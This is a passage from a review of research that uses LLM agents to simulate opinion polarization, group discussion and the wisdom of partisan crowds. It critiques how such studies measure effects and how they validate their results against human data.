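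In Piao and colleagues' simulations, the share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the other agents formed a left camp and a smaller right camp. Agents increasingly interacted within their own camp, until these exchanges made up 48.5% to 88.3% of the total, depending on the topic. When agents could not choose their contacts, because the network was fixed or partners were assigned at random, one camp ended up with about 75% of the agents. The outcome also depended on the topic, since agents discussing a flat Earth all strongly rejected the idea within ten rounds.

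The larger left camp reflects a bias in the model. In a separate test, Piao and colleagues paired agents who already agreed, and right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right. When agents had to check whether their messages and changes of opinion were consistent, and try again if not, the two camps became roughly equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that polarization comes from social interaction and not from the model's bias.

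Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the bias decides which camp is larger, but it doesn't explain why agents gave up neutrality. When agents update their opinions, they answer a prompt about whether they have "been persuaded to decide your tendency", and the neutral option on party allegiance is to have no tendency. This wording may lead agents to abandon neutrality whatever their contacts write. Some agents labeled neutral already leaned to one side. One of them, asked to explain its neutrality, declared strong support for the Democrats. In another run, 80% of agents started neutral and none held a strong opinion, yet two camps still formed. Piao and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is robust, but a prompt that discourages neutrality would produce the same result.

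The claim that the polarization is "human-like" rests partly on a comparison with Twitter. Piao and colleagues compared the final shares of left, neutral and right agents with three sets of Twitter data, on politics, gun control and abortion. The simulation differed from the Twitter data by 0.21 on average, while the human data sets they had collected differed from one another by 0.45 on average. This test is easy to pass because the human data vary so much. Neutral opinions make up 3% of the political blog sample and 43% of the Reddit sample. Comparing who hears from whom is more informative. In the simulation, 29.1% of agents received more than three quarters of their messages from like-minded agents, compared with 20.6% of Facebook users.

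Piao and colleagues also tested remedies on a simulated population that had already polarized. Telling agents that they had no confirmation bias reduced polarization by 11.8%, adding an influential neutral account reduced it by 8.8%, and letting agents hear only from moderate opponents reduced it by about 2%. However, the study measured polarization as the average distance from neutral, so a population that unanimously held the most extreme opinion would get the maximum score. The remedies made agents more moderate on average, but they may not have made the population less divided.

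Yang's claim that default societies do not polarize comes from an experiment run under very different conditions from this simulation. Yang's communities started far apart and could not drop their links, whereas Piao and colleagues' agents started mostly neutral and could stop talking to anyone they disliked. Moving away from opponents was also rare in Piao and colleagues' simulation, where only 0.82 to 2.12% of agents did it. Both results make sense if opposing agents draw together while they stay in contact, but avoid this when they can choose their contacts. In that case Yang's claim is too broad, but the experiment behind it is still valid. The age of the models could also play a part. Piao and colleagues also found polarization with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and ChatGLM, but these are all older than the models Yang tested.

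### Separation without choice

Cau and colleagues fixed the network and varied its homophily, the tendency of links to connect agents who agree. Half of their 100 agents strongly agreed that the ship of Theseus is still the same ship, and half strongly disagreed. At a homophily of 0 every link joins opponents, and at 1 agents are linked only to their own side. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved quickly towards agreeing with the statement when homophily was low, and more slowly as it rose. At a homophily of 1, several opinions persisted. Any change there is odd, because the published rule leaves both opinions alone when two agents already agree, so presumably a few links between the camps remained. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B kept their 50–50 split at every level of homophily.

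Separation slowed the loss of disagreement among Llama agents, while Gemma agents kept disagreeing even without it. Gemma agents did start to move when the prompt told them how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, and at low homophily they too drifted towards agreement with the statement. These experiments provide little evidence about how division begins, because all agents started at the ends of the scale and could not move further apart.

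Opinion still drifted towards agreement when only 10 agents supported the statement and 90 opposed it, provided that homophily was 0. At that setting, the 90 opponents are linked only to the 10 supporters, so at the start they never hear from anyone who shares their view. At intermediate levels of homophily, where opponents also met one another, opinions stayed mostly negative. The balanced groups are better evidence of a built-in lean, because the two sides were equally large and opinion still moved in one direction.

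Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues started their agents between the extremes, which left room for polarization. Each of the 100 agents had an opinion on remote work close to its community's and a prompt describing how stubborn it was. Over 200 steps, one agent at a time posted a message and its contacts updated their opinions. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. The maximum variance is 1, which means an even split between the two ends. Without a recommendation algorithm, the variance reached 0.64 and the average distance from neutral was 0.80, so most agents ended up near one end or the other.

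The population polarized substantially even without a recommendation algorithm, and adding one increased polarization only a little. Some versions of the algorithm created new links between users with shared contacts or similar views, and others showed posts to extra users without linking them. The variance rose by between 0.05 and 0.12, and all four increases were statistically significant. But recommendations also led agents to read more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the same number of posts read, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08, well within the variation between runs.

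The Colorado discussions suggest one possible reason. Like-minded groups there became more extreme, which pushed the wider population apart. Agents in a community that leaned one way likewise heard mostly from others who leaned the same way, but the study does not report how each community's average opinion changed, so this is a guess. Starting opinions clearly matter, though. When the same researchers placed two linked communities at −1 and +1, the variance fell, much as Yang's gap did.

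The number of contacts an agent has can matter as well as their opinions. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. The agents were choosing whether to share a post rather than what to believe, but if opinions work the same way, a result from a sparse network may not hold in a dense one.

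### Group polarization in a single group

None of these network studies directly tests group polarization. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does, using a design based on a 1969 experiment by the psychologists Moscovici and Zavalloni. Four agents start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discuss a question until they agree, and then give individual ratings again. Group polarization would raise the mean above its starting value of 1.5.

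The mean did not rise. It shifted by −0.09 across 24 configurations, which combined three language models with different prompt wordings. The standard deviation between configurations was 0.56, which gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the result is indistinguishable from no shift and hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 0.15. The final mean lay between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs, so the agents appear to have compromised.

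Liu and colleagues then added sentences to every agent's profile, one at a time, each based on an explanation of why groups do or don't polarize. The table shows how much each sentence changed the shift.

| Added sentence, in substance | Expected effect | Change in shift |
|---|---|---|
| You find it easier to agree with an argument you have not heard before | increase | +0.19 |
| You would rather say what you think than land in the middle | increase | +0.09 |
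| This is a question of fact, not opinion | increase | −0.03 |
| You care about this question | increase | −0.08 |
| You would rather not hold the group up | decrease | −0.23 |

Only the last effect was statistically reliable, and it was a shift towards moderation. The sentence about saying what you think raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run, but opinions stayed close to where they had been. Wording mattered about as much as any of these psychological mechanisms. One version of the agents' profile gave a shift of −0.44 with no sentence added.

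The need to reach agreement probably does not explain the compromise, because Stoner's students also had to agree unanimously and nearly all of their groups still shifted towards risk. A likelier cause is that the discussions were so short. With 2.5 turns per run, some of the four agents never spoke. Another possible cause is a lack of different arguments. Under persuasive arguments theory, groups shift only if their members know different arguments, and agents that run on the same language model can all draw on the same ones. Liu and colleagues' sentence about new arguments made agents more willing to accept them but did not supply any.

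## How simulated groups compare with human groups

To tell whether a simulated group behaves like a human one, researchers need to give people and agents the same task. Two projects led by Yun-Shiuan Chuang do this, one with factual estimates and the other with contested opinions.

### The wisdom of partisan crowds

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked 1,120 Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. For example, members of both parties overestimated the US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, which was 4.9%, and Republicans guessed higher than Democrats. Participants then had two chances to revise their answers, each time after seeing the average estimate of other people in their own party. Each party's average moved closer to the truth, and the parties moved closer together. The like-minded groups in Colorado had become more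 extreme, but they exchanged arguments about policy, whereas these participants exchanged only numerical estimates of facts.

Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, repeated the experiment with LLM agents. Each group had 35 agents from one party, and each agent saw the average estimate of four neighbours. The agents answered each of eight questions three times, and the researchers ran the procedure 12 times for each party. Some agents had a one-line persona ("a typical Democrat in the USA"), while others had a detailed one with a name, job, home town and interests. Some also had to reason step by step before answering.

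The study measures a group's error as how far its average guess is from the true value, as a percentage of that value. If a group's average guess for the 4.9% unemployment rate falls from 9.8% to 7.35%, its error falls from 100% to 50%. The partisan gap is the difference between the two parties in the same units. It is positive if the parties differ in the same direction as people do, and negative if they differ in the opposite one.

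| Group | Change in error | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | −33.16 | 33.35 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed persona | −7.59 | 5.23 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed persona, reasoning | −1.08 | 3.37 |
| GPT-3.5, one-line persona | −3.11 | −24.91 |
| GPT-3.5, one-line persona, reasoning | −2.07 | −22.20 |
| Vicuna-33B, detailed persona | −0.68 | 4.36 |
| Vicuna-33B, detailed persona, reasoning | +2.87 | 5.68 |
| Vicuna-33B, one-line persona | +0.49 | −0.14 |
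| Vicuna-33B, one-line persona, reasoning | +0.59 | 3.94 |

The best setting used GPT-3.5 agents with detailed personas and no step-by-step reasoning. These agents reproduced the direction of both human effects, but they reduced their error by less than a quarter as much as people did, and their partisan gap was less than a sixth as large as the human one.

The small gap is more striking because the prompts told agents what to believe. On all five questions where the human parties reliably differ, each agent's prompt included a partisan opinion, such as that Obama did a poor job of reducing unemployment. The agents' gap therefore says little about whether a persona produces partisan bias by itself. (In the published list of prompts, the Republican opinion for the question about unauthorized immigrants is about military spending, which looks like a copying mistake.)

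The difference in error reduction is harder to interpret. People cut their error by 54.15 points on four of the questions and by 12.16 on the other four, so the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. A group that starts close to the truth also has little error to reduce. Measuring the reduction as a share of the starting error would make the comparison fairer when a model starts with some correct answers.

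Persona detail had a large effect on GPT-3.5, whose partisan gap was in the opposite direction from the human one when personas were one line long. The effect of reasoning is less certain. Chuang and colleagues report that reasoning weakened error reduction by 4.63 points overall and increased the human-like partisan gap by 13.64, but simple averages of the figures in the table give about 2.8 and 1.6. Their overall figure for persona detail, 15.48, does match the table. In the best GPT-3.5 setting, reasoning made the partisan gap smaller.

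### Why the average improves

Seeing the group's average does not by itself make a group more accurate. Suppose three people guess 50, 70 and 90, for an average of 70, when the truth is 50. If the people at 50 and 90 both move halfway towards the average, the guesses become 60, 70 and 80, but the average stays at 70. If only the person at 90 moves halfway, the average falls to 66.7. According to Becker and colleagues, the wisdom of crowds arises because people who start out more accurate revise less and so pull the group towards the truth. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of stubborn extremists, with accurate people in place of extreme ones.

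Chuang and colleagues tested this explanation on agents by checking, for each question, whether agents with a larger initial error revised more. They adjusted for how far the feedback was from each agent's first answer, because an agent far from its neighbours has more reason to move. Error fell only on questions where this relationship was positive, and the researchers conclude that agents improve through the same mechanism as people.

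However, a model prior could produce the same pattern. If GPT-3.5 usually gives a roughly correct answer, an agent whose first guess was far off will probably give a better one on a second try, whatever its neighbours answer. The study reports no control group of agents that answered three times without feedback, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from social influence.

### Training on human answers

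Chuang and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of the desired output. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on Democrats' answers to four of the questions and another on Republicans' answers, and tested both on the other four questions. Before fine-tuning, the agents' error on the test questions rose by 2.31 points. Afterwards it fell by 14.10 points, compared with a fall of 12.16 for people. The partisan gap grew from 2.20 to 17.87, compared with 17.67 for people.

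The agents' answers closely matched people's on new questions, but the researchers had first discarded 29.94% of the agents' answers as extreme, compared with 8.64% of people's under the same rules. Many of the agents' discarded answers were negative unemployment rates, which are impossible. One of the training questions had asked about the change in unemployment, which can be negative, and the model apparently carried this over. Up to 84.52% of its estimates of the unemployment rate were negative. The unemployment-rate question was one of only two test questions with a known partisan direction, so the close match in the partisan gap depends partly on the few answers to it that remained.

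The study's "Human Likeness Index" makes the match between agents and people look better than it is. The index adds the reduction in error to the partisan gap, so larger effects raise the score whether or not they are closer to human ones. People score 66.5 across all eight questions, and agents that cut their error by 66.5 points but had no partisan gap would get the same score. On the four test questions, the fine-tuned agents score 31.97, which is higher than the 29.83 that people score.

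### The same discussion with people and with agents

Because people rarely discuss politics by exchanging numbers, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected conversations from 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 contested statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first rated their agreement in private from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. At the end, they gave another private rating. The data therefore show what every participant had seen before writing each message, which social media data rarely do.

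Chuang and colleagues simulated the groups by replacing each participant with an agent that received the person's demographic profile, opening rating and explanation, and first post. In the main test, the agents wrote the rest of the discussion. A language model rated their posts on the six-point scale, and the agents chose their own final private ratings.

The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group. A more negative number means disagreement fell more. The arrows go from the original model to the one fine-tuned on what other participants wrote.

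| Test | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, public posts | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
| New groups, private ratings | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| New topics, public posts | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |
| New topics, private ratings | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

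In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the simulated groups without fine-tuning over-converged, meaning they lost more disagreement than the matching human groups. The exception was Llama's public posts on new topics. Fine-tuning brought most of the figures much closer to the human ones, but on new topics the Qwen and Mistral groups still lost more than twice as much disagreement as the human groups.

The evidence that agents converge more than people is stronger for private ratings than for public posts. For posts in new groups, the figures are −0.18 ± 0.14 (standard error) for Llama and −0.08 ± 0.17 for people, so the difference could easily be chance. These errors are probably too large, because the formula treats the start and end of a discussion as unrelated samples even though they come from the same groups. In a separate check on 39 groups, the average distance between two members' private ratings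 fell by 0.44 among Llama agents and rose by 0.02 among people. Another check, in which people rated the opinions in 20 groups, also found more convergence among the agents. All three models in the table are small, so these figures may not apply to the most capable models.

### Do agents listen too much?

Chuang and colleagues link over-convergence to agents responding too strongly to their partners. People tended to move towards the opinion of the first person they talked to, and Llama agents did so more strongly. Fine-tuning brought the agents' response closer to that of people. In one discussion about whether news organizations report well on political leaders, a human participant began at 1 (certainly disagree) and still distrusted the large news organizations in the last round. The Llama agent with the same profile said it had changed its mind and finished at 6, while the fine-tuned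 agent finished at 1.

A model that tends towards moderate answers could also seem to follow its partners. An agent that starts at 6, the top of the scale, can only meet partners with the same rating or a lower one, so any move towards the middle is also a move towards most partners. Llama agents left the ends of the scale more often than people did. As in the study of partisan crowds, the researchers report no control in which agents reconsidered alone, so some of the apparent response to partners may come from the model's prior.

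GPT-4o mini agents converged more when the researchers removed each agent's opening opinion and first post from its memory. The fall in spread grew from 0.28 to 0.57 for posts and from 0.32 to 0.59 for private ratings. Reminding these agents where they started therefore preserves some disagreement, even though Probine and colleagues found that starting opinions had almost no weight in the models they tested. The agents still converged when the researchers changed the randomness of the model's output.

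### What counts as a match

Fine-tuned Llama agents match the average human outcome well but match individual changes less well. In new groups, the spread of private ratings fell by 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. On a scale from 1 to 6, the change in an agent's private rating differed from the change in its human counterpart's by 0.90 points on average, which is still much closer than the original model's 1.73.

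Predicting what will happen in a particular new group is harder still. After fine-tuning, the predicted change in a group's private spread was off by 0.56 on average, more than five times the average change among people. A researcher could therefore use the simulation to learn that such groups keep most of their disagreement, but not to predict which groups will lose it. Part of this error may be impossible to remove, because people's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the discussion. The study's baselines do not include a prediction that nobody changes their mind, which would be a useful comparison.

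Chuang and colleagues also used the test groups to decide which stage of the models' fine-tuning to keep, so the test was not fully independent. A separate set of groups would have been better, though the effect is probably small because there were only a few stages to choose from.

A fitted DeGroot equation is a useful baseline for comparison with the language models. In the version used here, each person averages only their own opinion and their first partner's. For public posts, the fitted weight on a person's own opinion was 0.857. Two partners at 2 and 5 would therefore move to about 2.43 and 4.57 after one update and 2.74 and 4.26 after a second, cutting the gap between them by about half. On average, the equation over-converges even more than Llama, reducing public spread by 0.37. Yet it predicts the change in each group's spread well, perhaps because its errors are rarely very large.

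The equation has only two fitted weights, one for public opinions and one for private opinions. If it predicts how the spread of a group's opinions changes as well as a language model does, generating the conversation has not improved the prediction.

### The argument over validation

Most simulations have had much weaker tests. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that use interacting LLM agents to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some of these judgments came from another language model. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence.

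Even an objective comparison can test the wrong features of a simulation. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation must be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. For instance, researchers studying how a recommendation algorithm affects arguments on social media need to show that agents share posts and respond to one another as real users do. Showing that agents write like users helps little. Larooij and Törnberg call for a test that fits the purpose, evidence from people, and results that hold across repeated runs. By this standard, the resemblance to Twitter that Piao and colleagues report is relevant to the final distribution of opinions but does not validate the process that produced it.

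Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a model's training data may include the experiments it is supposed to reproduce. GPT-3.5's training data could include the human study of partisan crowds, which appeared in 2019. But even if it did, the agents reproduced the study's result only faintly before fine-tuning.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, an earlier version of the review. They describe two ways a simulation can teach us about society. It can be a realistic model carefully fitted to data, or a thought experiment so simple that anyone can see why the result follows. They doubt that LLM agents suit either purpose, because the agents are hard to fit to real people and too complicated to explain anything simply. Fine-tuning on human discussions partly answers the doubt about realism, at least for short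 conversations among four people, but it doesn't make the agents easier to understand.

The review's earlier version also criticizes most studies for drawing conclusions from a single run. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the simulation. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Whether agents received the same persona as a paragraph or as a list changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

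A game about cooperation doesn't show that opinion change is equally fragile. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, but they fixed the agents' opinions to study who interacted with whom. In Liu and colleagues' group discussions, which are more relevant, the wording of the agents' profile did matter.

Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs modest checks. If it is used to explain why opinions polarize, researchers should also vary the agents' memory, the way they interact and the wording of their prompts. Simulations that guide policy need the strongest evidence. This is a reasonable answer to critics who would use simulations only to generate hypotheses, because a result that holds across many such changes deserves more weight than one that doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence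 from people.

Defenders of LLM simulations can also point out that older simulations were hardly better, since they often used rules that researchers had invented and judged by whether the results looked plausible. LLM agents can at least take part in the same conversation as people, so researchers can find exactly where the agents go wrong and try to correct it, as in the experiments on four-person discussions.

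Checking that a result holds across models cannot replace comparing it with human data. Llama, Qwen and Mistral agents all lost more private disagreement than the people they were simulating. A researcher who compared only the models would have wrongly concluded that discussion removes much of people's private disagreement.
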